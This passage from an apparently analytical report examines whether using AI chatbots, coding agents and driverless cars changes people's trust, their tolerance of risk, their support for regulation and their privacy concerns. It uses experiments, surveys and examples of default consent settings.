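A later American experiment measured people's comfort with AI and support for regulation before and after they used it. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 participants into online discussion groups of five. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and the others had one of four tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on draft comments, or ideas for starting a conversation.

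The table shows how much each tool changed people's answers relative to the control group, in points on a five-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| AI tool | Comfort with AI on social media | Agreement that AI should be regulated |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | +0.41 (0.18 to 0.64) | 0.00 (−0.24 to 0.24) |
| Suggested replies | +0.25 (0.02 to 0.48) | −0.08 (−0.33 to 0.16) |
| Feedback on drafts | +0.07 (−0.16 to 0.30) | +0.09 (−0.15 to 0.33) |
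| Conversation starters | +0.04 (−0.19 to 0.27) | +0.02 (−0.23 to 0.26) |

The chat assistant made people clearly more comfortable with AI on social media. Their agreement that AI-generated content is accurate and reliable also rose by 0.26 points. Yet people in groups with the assistant rated one another's comments as less informative and lower in quality than people without AI did, so the assistant seems to have made the discussion worse.

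Demand effects probably don't explain the whole increase in comfort. Møller and colleagues told participants in all four AI conditions that they had been selected to try an AI tool, so politeness alone should have raised comfort in all four. Comfort clearly rose only with the chat assistant, though it may also have risen with suggested replies. Participants might still have been more polite about a tool they enjoyed.

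Greater comfort did not noticeably reduce support for regulation. This does not contradict the British result, because the experiment by Møller and colleagues could have missed an effect of that size. If the chat assistant led one person in ten to move from "agree" to the middle of the scale, average agreement would fall by only 0.1 points, well within the interval in the table. The experiment rules out a fall in support for regulation as large as the rise in comfort, but not a modest fall.

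Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the analysis appears to treat people's answers as independent, although members of a discussion group influence one another. The condition for each tool had about 135 people in only 27 discussion groups.

The wording of the regulation question matters too. Møller and colleagues asked whether AI should be regulated "to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use", which few people would reject after using a chatbot for half an hour. Haslberger and colleagues asked about limits on the use of some forms of AI, which participants could see as more of a threat to a tool they had just found useful. The difference fits the self-interest theory, in which users resist restrictions on the product but not oversight in general.

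Neither experiment included questions about the companies that develop AI, and earlier research is little help. Haslberger and colleagues note that economists had mostly studied how AI affects productivity, while political scientists had studied the use of AI in decisions about citizens but not citizens' own use of it.

Employers could help fill this gap when they introduce an AI assistant. If they gave it to randomly chosen staff first, the rest would serve as a control group until their turn came. If 65% of staff initially supported stricter regulation, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change. That is roughly ten times the number who used each tool in the social media experiment, but a large employer could provide that many. Staff would need to answer in confidence, since some might hesitate to criticise a product their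 employer had just bought.

### From five minutes to a month of conversation

Longer trials show whether people become more willing to use AI in new ways. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial and two short experiments on emotional support. In the short experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them, largely at random, to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to AI chose AI for future conversations, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person.

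Most of the gap between the two groups arose because talking to a person made people more willing to do so again, not because five minutes with a chatbot greatly increased their willingness to confide in one. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of people assigned to AI had already preferred it, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among people assigned to a human, the share who preferred AI fell from about 62% to 46%. These changes are approximate because the questions before and after the conversation were not identical.

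People who had talked to AI rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, whichever partner they had originally wanted. Evidently, people can think better of a chatbot without changing their minds about when to use it.

The longer trial, a collaboration with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would choose AI for talking about personal issues.

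| Daily conversation topic | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share of participants who would choose AI rose from 25% to 32%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82% to 77% (participants could choose both). Everyone used ChatGPT, so other events that month could explain part of this overall change. The differences between topics are better evidence, since news about AI should have reached all three groups equally.

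Those differences suggest that accepting one use of AI does not automatically lead people to accept others. People who discussed non-personal topics with a chatbot every day for a month became no more willing to discuss personal ones. If using a chatbot for one purpose doesn't make people more willing to use it for another, there is less reason to expect it to make them more accepting of the developer's conduct. But liking a product in general might affect people's opinions of the company more easily than their willingness to do something as sensitive as confiding in a machine.

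Random assignment should have made the groups similar, but before the conversations began, the personal-topic group was already 11 points more willing to choose AI than the non-personal group. With groups of about equal size, chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 remained in the analysis, and people uncomfortable discussing personal matters may have been more likely to drop out of the personal-topic group. Shi and colleagues still found a clear difference between the topics after adjusting for people's initial preference, but that adjustment can't remove every difference that dropout might have caused.

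*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared active users of AI with people who kept to a baseline level of use. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more among the active users, and satisfaction by 11 points more. These differences exclude the effects of events that influenced both groups equally. The result suggests that people can become attached to a product faster than they become satisfied with it.

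If only one group in a trial has a daily task, that group may change because of the routine, the reminders or the attention from researchers. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group therefore used a companion chatbot, designed for friendly conversation, while the control group played word games. Both platforms were new to participants, had game-like features and rewards, and showed advertisements for subscriptions. Any difference between the groups after 21 days is more likely to come from the chatbot than from having something new to do each day.

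These results don't show whether a month of using a chatbot makes people trust the company behind it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the main report on the trial with OpenAI, reports participants' trust in the chatbot, which they rated only at the end. People who trusted it more were also more emotionally dependent on it. Without a rating from the start, the researchers could not tell whether the month of use had raised trust or whether the people who trusted ChatGPT most had done so all along.

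## What experienced users let AI do without asking

Surveys and experiments mostly measure what people say about AI. Coding agents, which write and run software for a person, also leave records of what people let AI do, because users can approve each action or tell the agent to stop asking. These records show that experienced users allow more autonomy. It is less clear that they have become more tolerant of risk, and surveys on driverless cars suggest that people who are comfortable with a machine can still want others to oversee it.

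### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). At the time, Claude Code required approval by default before each action, such as running a command, but users could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, people used it in over 40%.

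Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users let AI do more without asking because they supervise it differently. New users approve every step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it needs redirecting. People could also be growing more tolerant, and no longer checking because nothing has gone wrong.

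Interruptions can replace approvals as a protection only if people use them to prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the common reasons concern getting the job done. Interruptions could also rise without people becoming more vigilant. An agent that doesn't stop for approval works longer at a time, leaving more time to interrupt it, and experienced users may give it harder tasks.

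Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, better supports the company's reading. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. This suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain delegation, since the people best able to judge the results delegated the most. However, "expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone who has used the agent for a long time.

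### Who is left after 750 sessions

The rise in automatic approval may also come from selection. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These were very heavy users, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many sessions.

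As with dropout from a panel, users leaving can change an average even if nobody changes their behaviour. If 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 leave, the rate of automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%.

If developers who give coding agents more autonomy are also more likely to keep using them, average autonomy will rise with experience even if no individual grants more. This selection effect requires lasting differences between developers, which a recent survey found. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%.

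Users may also have given Claude Code more freedom because it had become more reliable. Among Anthropic's own staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But better models probably don't explain the whole change, because the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, growing steadily instead of jumping with each new model.

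### Habit at the approval prompt

Users turn on automatic approval deliberately, but they can also stop supervising while still clicking "approve". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the agent's plans. The company was arguing for a new default that would spare users most of these prompts, so it had a reason to emphasise how poorly people review them.

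A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless and useful, so the 97% figure alone does not show carelessness. Plans also invite more disagreement than requests to read a file, since a user may reject a safe plan because another would work better. To measure attention, researchers need to include requests that users should refuse.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

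Habituation could explain the decline. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session, so attention dulled by a long session can't explain most of the failure. Some testers may have learned to click through prompts in earlier work, and others may not have understood the command.

The setting makes the result harder to apply to ordinary work. Testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, although knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Unless the researchers randomized when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who saw it after 50 prompts may also have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking through prompts more quickly.

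Some practitioners also say they have become less careful. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee said, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. The same warning applies to researchers who want to use approvals to measure acceptance.

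Experienced users still had limits. In the same survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. People may be less strict in practice than these answers suggest. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% of developers said they often approved requests to read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. The two surveys questioned different people, so they can't show whether anyone broke their own rules.

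Wu and colleagues also found no sign that people who grant more autonomy make up for it with other kinds of care. Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting what the agent could access. Even among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code will not necessarily reveal that an agent deleted a file or sent data elsewhere while working.

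These findings are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply replace one form of supervision with an equally good one. But they rely on developers' reports of their own habits, and the sample was not representative of developers.

Developers who knew of problems with agents also tended to review the agents' actions less closely. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The odds ratio was 2.76 (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78) after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents and how the researchers had recruited them. Most developers in the survey were also very concerned about leaked data and unsafe commands. They permitted actions that worried them, perhaps out of habit, resignation or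 a judgment that the time saved was worth the risk.

### How a default makes autonomy normal

What users let AI do without asking also depends on the default settings developers choose. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans so that an automated check replaced the user's approval of each action. People who had never chosen a setting were switched automatically. Those who had chosen a different default might see one prompt inviting them to switch, and those with a pinned default kept it. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most Claude apps.

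In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 20 insist on automatic approval, 20 insist on approving each action themselves, and 60 keep whatever setting they are given. Changing the default from manual to automatic approval raises the number who let the agent work without asking from 20 to 80. Recorded autonomy quadruples, but nobody has become more tolerant of it. The same problem arises with data when a developer trains on conversations by default.

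Attitudes may then follow behaviour. People who start using an agent after the change may never have to approve each step, so they have nothing to compare the new arrangement with. Users who switch back to manual approval will work more slowly than their colleagues, and managers may set deadlines that assume everyone lets the agent act without asking. Greater autonomy could become normal without most users having chosen it, and after a year or two, asking whether agents should seek approval before acting could sound like a proposal to take something away.

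The new default may well protect people better than they protected themselves when they were tired of approving prompts. Anthropic reports that the default blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers rejected. But we can't tell from approval records whether users wanted it. People approve nearly everything, which could justify either asking them less often or asking better questions. Salerno and colleagues recommend making important actions easier to review and showing clearly which ones can be undone. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects.

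### Comfort with driverless cars

Most people who use coding agents work with software. Driverless taxis show what happens when a wider range of people hand control to AI and a mistake can kill both the user and a bystander.

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who have not. *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a February Pew survey in which 71% of all adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in one. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 and found that 7% had ridden in one (*America meets the self-driving car*). An earlier study by the market research company J.D. Power, covered in ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*, compared robotaxi riders with the general population.

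| Source | Measure | Had ridden | Had not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| ITS Digest | Confident about riding | 76% | 20% |

Selection must explain part of these gaps. In the survey by Batur and Pendyala, 18% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 3% of those with some college education or an associate degree. Men were more than twice as likely as women to have ridden in one. Men and people with graduate degrees were also more comfortable with driverless cars in general.

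Before-and-after studies suggest that the ride itself also affects trust. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first trip in a commercial driverless taxi, a ride of about 40 minutes in Guangzhou, China. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to pay for such rides rose only among men, so trusting the car more did not always mean wanting to use it more.

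Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, surveyed 166 people at a 2019 conference on automated vehicles in Florida. Before riding about 200 metres in a test car, 72 agreed that the technology was safe, and afterwards 131 did. The number who were neutral fell from 81 to 28, and the number who disagreed fell from 13 to 7. Most of the shift therefore came from people who had been neutral, much as ChatGPT use in the Danish panel was linked to new opinions mainly among the undecided. People who drive automated cars may respond similarly. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), drivers' trust rose by more than one standard deviation after their first trip in real traffic.

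The change took place within an hour, so news coverage can't explain it, but politeness could. The Guangzhou riders shared the car with two researchers, and the laboratory that built the Florida car belonged to the university that led the survey. None of these studies randomly assigned people to ride or not, so they can't separate the effect of the ride from the effect of taking part in a study and answering the same questions twice.

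They also mainly show how people react when things go well. The Guangzhou cars had no failures, and a smooth 40-minute ride provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare crash. Trust can rise or fall even during smooth rides. In a companion study, *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis* (2025), Wang, Hu and colleagues asked 30 first-time riders to rate their trust every two minutes. It rose steadily for 11 people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and fluctuated for the other 16. Cautious driving raised trust, while a puzzling lane change or a failure to slow down lowered it. Riders could see these small errors as they happened, but people often can't when an agent is working in the background.

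Living near robotaxis may make people more confident about riding in one, even if they never have. ITS Digest reports that 34% of non-riders in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding, compared with 20% of people without experience in the general population. The keenest residents of those cities had presumably already ridden, which should have left the remaining non-riders less confident than average. But robotaxi companies may choose to launch in cities whose residents already like new technology. Polls in the same cities before and after a launch would help show whether the robotaxis raised confidence.

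### What a permission shows about risks to other people

A permission is evidence about a bargain between a user and a product. A user who considers only their own interests will let an agent act when

*b* > *p* × *h*,

where *b* is the benefit to the user, *p* is the probability of harm and *h* is the cost of that harm to the user. Harm to anyone else doesn't appear. Suppose an unchecked action saves $2 of the user's time and has a one in 1,000 chance of an error that costs the user $500 and other people $5,000. The user's expected loss is 50 cents, so the permission is worth giving. Other people's expected loss is $5, more than the user gains.

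Most people care about others, but we can't tell how much from the permissions they give AI. Wu and colleagues identified 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. They may be willing to expose others to these risks, or they may expect later tests and inspections to catch any mistake, in which case their permission depends on someone else's oversight.

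In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users trusted driverless taxis partly because of government regulation. They also felt safer when companies had tested the cars in stages, with safety operators on board, before opening the service to the public. The rules are part of why these people ride, so their riding doesn't show that they see no need for rules.

Batur and Pendyala provide the most direct evidence. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport and to support public investment in it. But the two groups were equally likely to agree that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI, and that people should be able to take manual control if something goes wrong. About three in four adults agreed with each statement. Riders are disproportionately enthusiasts, so we might have expected them to want less oversight even if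 riding had no effect on their views. A question about a specific and costly rule might still have divided the two groups.

Experience with a product can therefore change people's views on some public questions, such as whether to spend money on it, without weakening their wish for control over the companies that run it. This matters when developers draw political conclusions from usage records. Anthropic argued from its February data that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on habituation supports that argument, but it does not show that users want developers to decide for themselves how much risk to impose on the public.

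Letting an agent edit one's files is even weaker evidence of what a person will accept from frontier AI development. The user can limit the agent's access, inspect much of its work and withdraw permission later. People exposed to the risks of a newly released model may never have used it, and they can't limit those risks by changing a setting. Researchers could test whether the two kinds of tolerance go together by asking consenting users about regulation before and after they switch to automatic approval. Support for strict rules should fall among those who switch if the change reflects a general tolerance of risk, and stay about the same if it reflects habit or a new way of supervising.

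## Use of AI and tolerance of data collection

Heavy AI users worry about privacy roughly as much as non-users do, yet many users give chatbots sensitive information. Some think the service is worth the risk. Others object to what happens to their data but see little point in refusing, and many don't know that developers train on their conversations. Sharing data is therefore weak evidence that someone approves of how developers use it.

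### Worry about data among users and non-users

Gottfried and colleagues report that in February 2026, 71% of American adults expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3% expected it to become more secure. Their overview doesn't give separate figures for chatbot users, who make up 49% of adults. The share of users who expect less security could therefore be anywhere from 41%, if every non-user expects it, to 100%.

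The closest substitute is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, in which heavy users and non-users were equally pessimistic about privacy.

In one poll, people who had given AI tools their own medical information were modestly less concerned about privacy than other people. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 American adults and found that 77% were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Among those who had entered their own, 65% were concerned, though only a quarter were very concerned. This group made up 13% of adults, so about 79% of everyone else must have been concerned, a gap of 14 percentage points. The group included only about 190 respondents, so the gap has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

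Users and non-users differed far more in how much they trusted the answers. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. People can evidently come to rely on a chatbot's answers while still worrying about what its developer does with their questions.

Users should be less worried than non-users even if use has no effect, because worried people are more likely to stay away. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of non-users cited concern about their personal information as at least a minor reason for not using them. The gap KFF found could come entirely from less worried people being more willing to upload a test result. It is more surprising that the Annenberg survey found no gap. Use may make people slightly more worried,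 which would offset the selection effect, or a general question about AI's effect on privacy may not capture the personal worries that keep people away.

### Three explanations for sharing despite worry

Research on earlier online services offers three explanations for why people share information while saying they worry about it. According to the privacy paradox, people's concerns about online privacy are unrelated to what they share. According to the privacy calculus, people weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks, so a worried person may still share if the benefit is large enough. The third is resignation. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) describes people who want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to.

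People who weigh the benefits of sharing data against the privacy risks may decide to share because their alternatives are poor. KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health advice said a major reason was that they could not afford a doctor or other provider. Someone in that position may sensibly upload a test result without believing that the developer should be free to keep it.

Resignation can be just as rational, as Draper and Turow argue. In the simplest version of the privacy calculus, a person shares when

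*B* > *R*,

where *B* is the benefit of sharing and *R* is the expected harm. But refusing may not remove all of the harm, since the company may learn much the same thing in other ways. If *R*₀ is the harm that a person expects even after refusing, it makes sense to share when

*B* > *R* − *R*₀.

Suppose that uploading a document saves someone $1 worth of time, and that they expect $3 of harm from what the developer knows about them. If they think refusing would reduce the harm only to $2.50, they upload the document, because refusing would cost them $1 and prevent only 50 cents of harm. Someone who expected only 50 cents of harm in total, all of it avoidable by refusing, would upload it too. Both people look the same in a record of uploads, although the first objects to the developer's conduct much more than the second.

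If an independent auditor convinced both people that a control worked and that refusing would end the harm completely, the first would now avoid $3 of harm by refusing and would stop uploading. The second would still avoid only 50 cents and would keep uploading. If the privacy paradox held, changes in how worried people were would not affect what they shared.

Draper and Turow also argue that routine corporate practices encourage people to feel helpless. In *Data disaffection*, Grover, Widera and Ananny (2025) extend this idea to the shared feelings that lead people to accept the accumulation of data as inevitable. People who see it as inevitable might stop telling pollsters about any concerns, in which case a fall in stated worry would be weak evidence of approval.

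### The best panel on concern and sharing

The best evidence on the privacy paradox predates chatbots. For *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox* (2023), Dienlin, Masur and Trepte interviewed a representative sample of 1,403 Germans three times, six months apart. The interviews ran from May 2014 to May 2015, according to an article by Palloks for the University of Vienna. The researchers used the random-intercept model described earlier.

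People who were more concerned about privacy than others shared slightly less personal information online and had much more negative attitudes towards sharing it. People also shared slightly less when they were more concerned than usual.

This counts against the strict form of the privacy paradox, because concern was linked to behaviour. But that link was weak, while the link between concern and attitudes to sharing was strong. Resignation would produce this pattern, since people who dislike sharing but feel powerless would change their opinions more than their behaviour. The privacy calculus would also produce it if the benefits of social networks usually outweighed the worry.

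The within-person result also doesn't establish that worry made people share less. News of a leak could have raised concern and led people to post less at about the same time. Someone who posted less for another reason may also have become more critical of people who post a lot.

The weak link between privacy concern and sharing on social networks may not carry over to chatbots. People post on social networks partly so that others will see it, whereas a conversation with a chatbot feels private, and the developer may be its only other reader. If the link is just as weak for AI, people could tell chatbots much more over the next few years without becoming any less worried.

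### Two small studies of AI users that disagree

Two studies measured worry about data as people gained experience with AI, and they point in opposite directions.

Concern about privacy and data fell during the North Carolina transport department's trial of Microsoft's Copilot, described earlier. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* reports the answers of 124 employees, divided into those whose overall view of Copilot held steady or improved and those whose view worsened. Across both groups, about 56% selected privacy or data as a concern before the trial and 22% did so eight weeks later. The same people answered both times, so a fall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

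It is much less clear that using Copilot caused the fall. Before they got access, employees had to complete one to two hours of training, which covered data privacy and security. The department also told them not to enter confidential information and limited Copilot to its own approved systems. No comparison group had the training and the rules without Copilot, so the fall could reflect reassurance from the employer.

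Growing fondness for Copilot doesn't explain the fall in privacy concern either. Among the 21 employees whose overall view of Copilot had worsened, the share with privacy concerns fell from 57% to 19%, much as it did among the rest. Average trust in Copilot hardly changed (3.20 before and 3.24 after, on a five-point scale), while the share of employees worried about jobs and skills rose from about 17% to 44%. One of the four trust questions asked about Copilot's handling of sensitive data, but the study reports only the average of all four.

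*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. Between the first wave and the last, average confidence in data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale. Over the same period, the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9.

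This study is even weaker evidence. Its participants were all volunteers, with 21 in the first wave, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, and some people joined or left between waves. If we treat the first and last waves as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the data-safety rating runs from a fall of about 2.2 points to a rise of 0.2. The decline could be due to chance, or the people who joined later could have been more sceptical from the start.

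The two groups may also have been judging different terms of data use. Everyone in the last German wave used ChatGPT, while the transport employees used a product their employer had configured and restricted. As noted earlier, OpenAI trains on conversations from personal accounts by default but not on those of business customers. Falling worry in North Carolina and rising worry in Germany could both be reasonable responses to what the companies were doing, and the terms may have mattered more than the amount of use.

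### Users who hold back

Interviews are better at showing why people share or withhold information, but they don't show how common each reason is. For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, 18 of whom used their main AI tool at least once a day. They didn't mention privacy or security when recruiting participants, which made the sample less likely to include only people who already cared about the subject.

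Ten of the 21 were uneasy about using AI for more sensitive purposes, such as legal problems, unpublished creative work or tasks for an employer. Three had cut back on some tools or stopped using them because they were unsure how the companies handled data. One of the three stopped signing in after learning that other people's ChatGPT conversations had appeared in Google search results, and now asked only generic questions. She had liked the personalised answers she lost by doing this, but said giving up her privacy for them was "not a good tradeoff".

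Her reaction fits the privacy calculus, because she changed what she shared when she learned of a new risk. A researcher who counted only whether she still used ChatGPT would have missed this change. People can keep using AI daily, and even use it more, while withholding their most sensitive information.

Other participants sounded more resigned. Eight doubted what companies publish about privacy and security, and three doubted that the privacy controls worked. "I don't have a lot of faith in those toggle switches," one said. Another started reading the privacy policies, soon got bored and decided to go ahead anyway, but felt a little better for having looked.

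Ten participants treated a tool's popularity as a sign that it protected users well. One felt fairly safe with ChatGPT because any problem would affect everybody else too. If many people reason this way, the spread of AI could make the public more tolerant of data practices without anyone learning what those practices are. People would be reassured by how many others use a product more than by their own experience with it.

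Only people who had used an AI tool could take part, and most were frequent users. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about people who gave up AI altogether over privacy, or who never started using it.

### When developers change the terms

When a developer changes its terms, users may have to consider its data practices for the first time. In late August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train its models on conversations from personal accounts if users allowed it. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep data for up to five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they refused. Business customers kept their existing terms.

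The design of the consent screen favoured agreeing to training. According to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), existing users saw a pop-up with a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, already on, that allowed training on their chats. They could click "Not now", but only until the deadline.

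Anthropic and Wheeler (2025) described the same switch in opposite terms. Anthropic's *Model training notice* refers to data the user "has opted into" sharing for training. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic had previously trained on conversations only if users turned the setting on. Each description is partly right, because users had to click something, but the easiest click allowed training.

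Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, planned to train AI on European users' posts unless they objected. In 2024 it sent 2 billion notifications and emails that linked to an objection form, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The privacy campaign group noyb responded by filing complaints in Germany, France and nine other countries, CoinGeek's *European privacy group files complaints against Meta AI data scraping* reported.

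Meta later set May 27, 2025 as the date it would begin using adult European users' public data to train AI, and the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explained how to object. The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) complained that Meta was relying on its "legitimate interest" as its legal ground for using personal data instead of asking for consent.

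A German court found in a preliminary assessment that Meta's training was lawful without consent, after weighing Meta's interests and the measures it had taken to protect users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling*. The decision settled only the urgent proceedings, and heise online's *Urgent decision* reported that the parties could still bring a full case. It also reported that the data protection officer for the state of Hesse had urged people to opt out as soon as possible.

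These disputes show that organised groups objected strongly, but complaints are a poor measure of what users think. A campaign group can bring a case on a matter that few users care about, and users can't complain about a practice they don't know about.

Opt-out rates would be more informative, but neither Anthropic nor Meta appears to have published one. The nearest substitute is a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that noyb commissioned and reported in *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025). It found that 27% had never heard of Meta's plans to use their data. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. People aged 16 to 30 were the least likely to recall hearing from Meta, at 21% compared with 48% of those over 60.

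noyb was preparing possible legal action against Meta, so it had an interest in the result. Its headline figure also needs care, because the 93% who did not say they wanted Meta to use their data may include people who don't mind. Still, a company with widespread approval would expect more than 7% to want what it was doing.

Many Americans are also unaware that companies use conversations with AI for training. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that this happens. Once they knew, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and may have framed the questions accordingly, but the result points to a gap in all three explanations, because people can't weigh a risk or be resigned to it if they haven't heard of it.

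### The same preferences under different defaults

Opt-out rates would still need careful interpretation, because the share of people who allow training depends heavily on how a developer asks. Suppose that 10 users in 100 want a developer to train on their conversations, 30 don't care and 60 would rather it didn't. Half of each group notices the setting, and 40% of those who notice it and want to change it do so. Then 88 users would allow training if it were on by default, and 2 would if it were off by default.

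If training is off by default, 5 of the 10 people in favour notice the setting and 2 turn it on. If training is on by default, 30 of the 60 people against it notice the setting and 12 turn it off, which leaves 88 people in the training data.

A developer could instead require everyone to answer. If it preselects neither option and the 30 people who don't care split evenly, 25 people allow training. If it sets the switch to "on", as Anthropic did, the people who don't care will probably leave it on. Suppose half of those who would rather refuse also click through without changing it. Then 70 people allow training.

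| How the developer asks | Users who allow training | Of these, users who would rather not |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default (opt-in) | 2 | 0 |
| Required choice, nothing selected | 25 | 0 |
| Required choice, switch set to "on" | 70 | 30 |
| On by default (opt-out) | 88 | 48 |

The preferences are the same in every row. With training on by default, the developer could truthfully report that only 12% of users had opted out, even though most of the people whose conversations it used for training would have preferred that it didn't.

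Defaults can also hide a real change in attitudes. Suppose a year of using the product leads 20 of the 60 people who opposed training to stop caring. If training is on by default, the number who allow it rises only from 88 to 92, and if it is off by default, the number stays at 2. If users must choose and neither option is preselected, the number rises from 25 to 35.

An opt-out rate can also change when attitudes don't. If news coverage raised the share of users who notice the setting from 50% to 80%, about 19 people would opt out instead of 12. That would look like falling tolerance, even though nobody had changed their mind about training.

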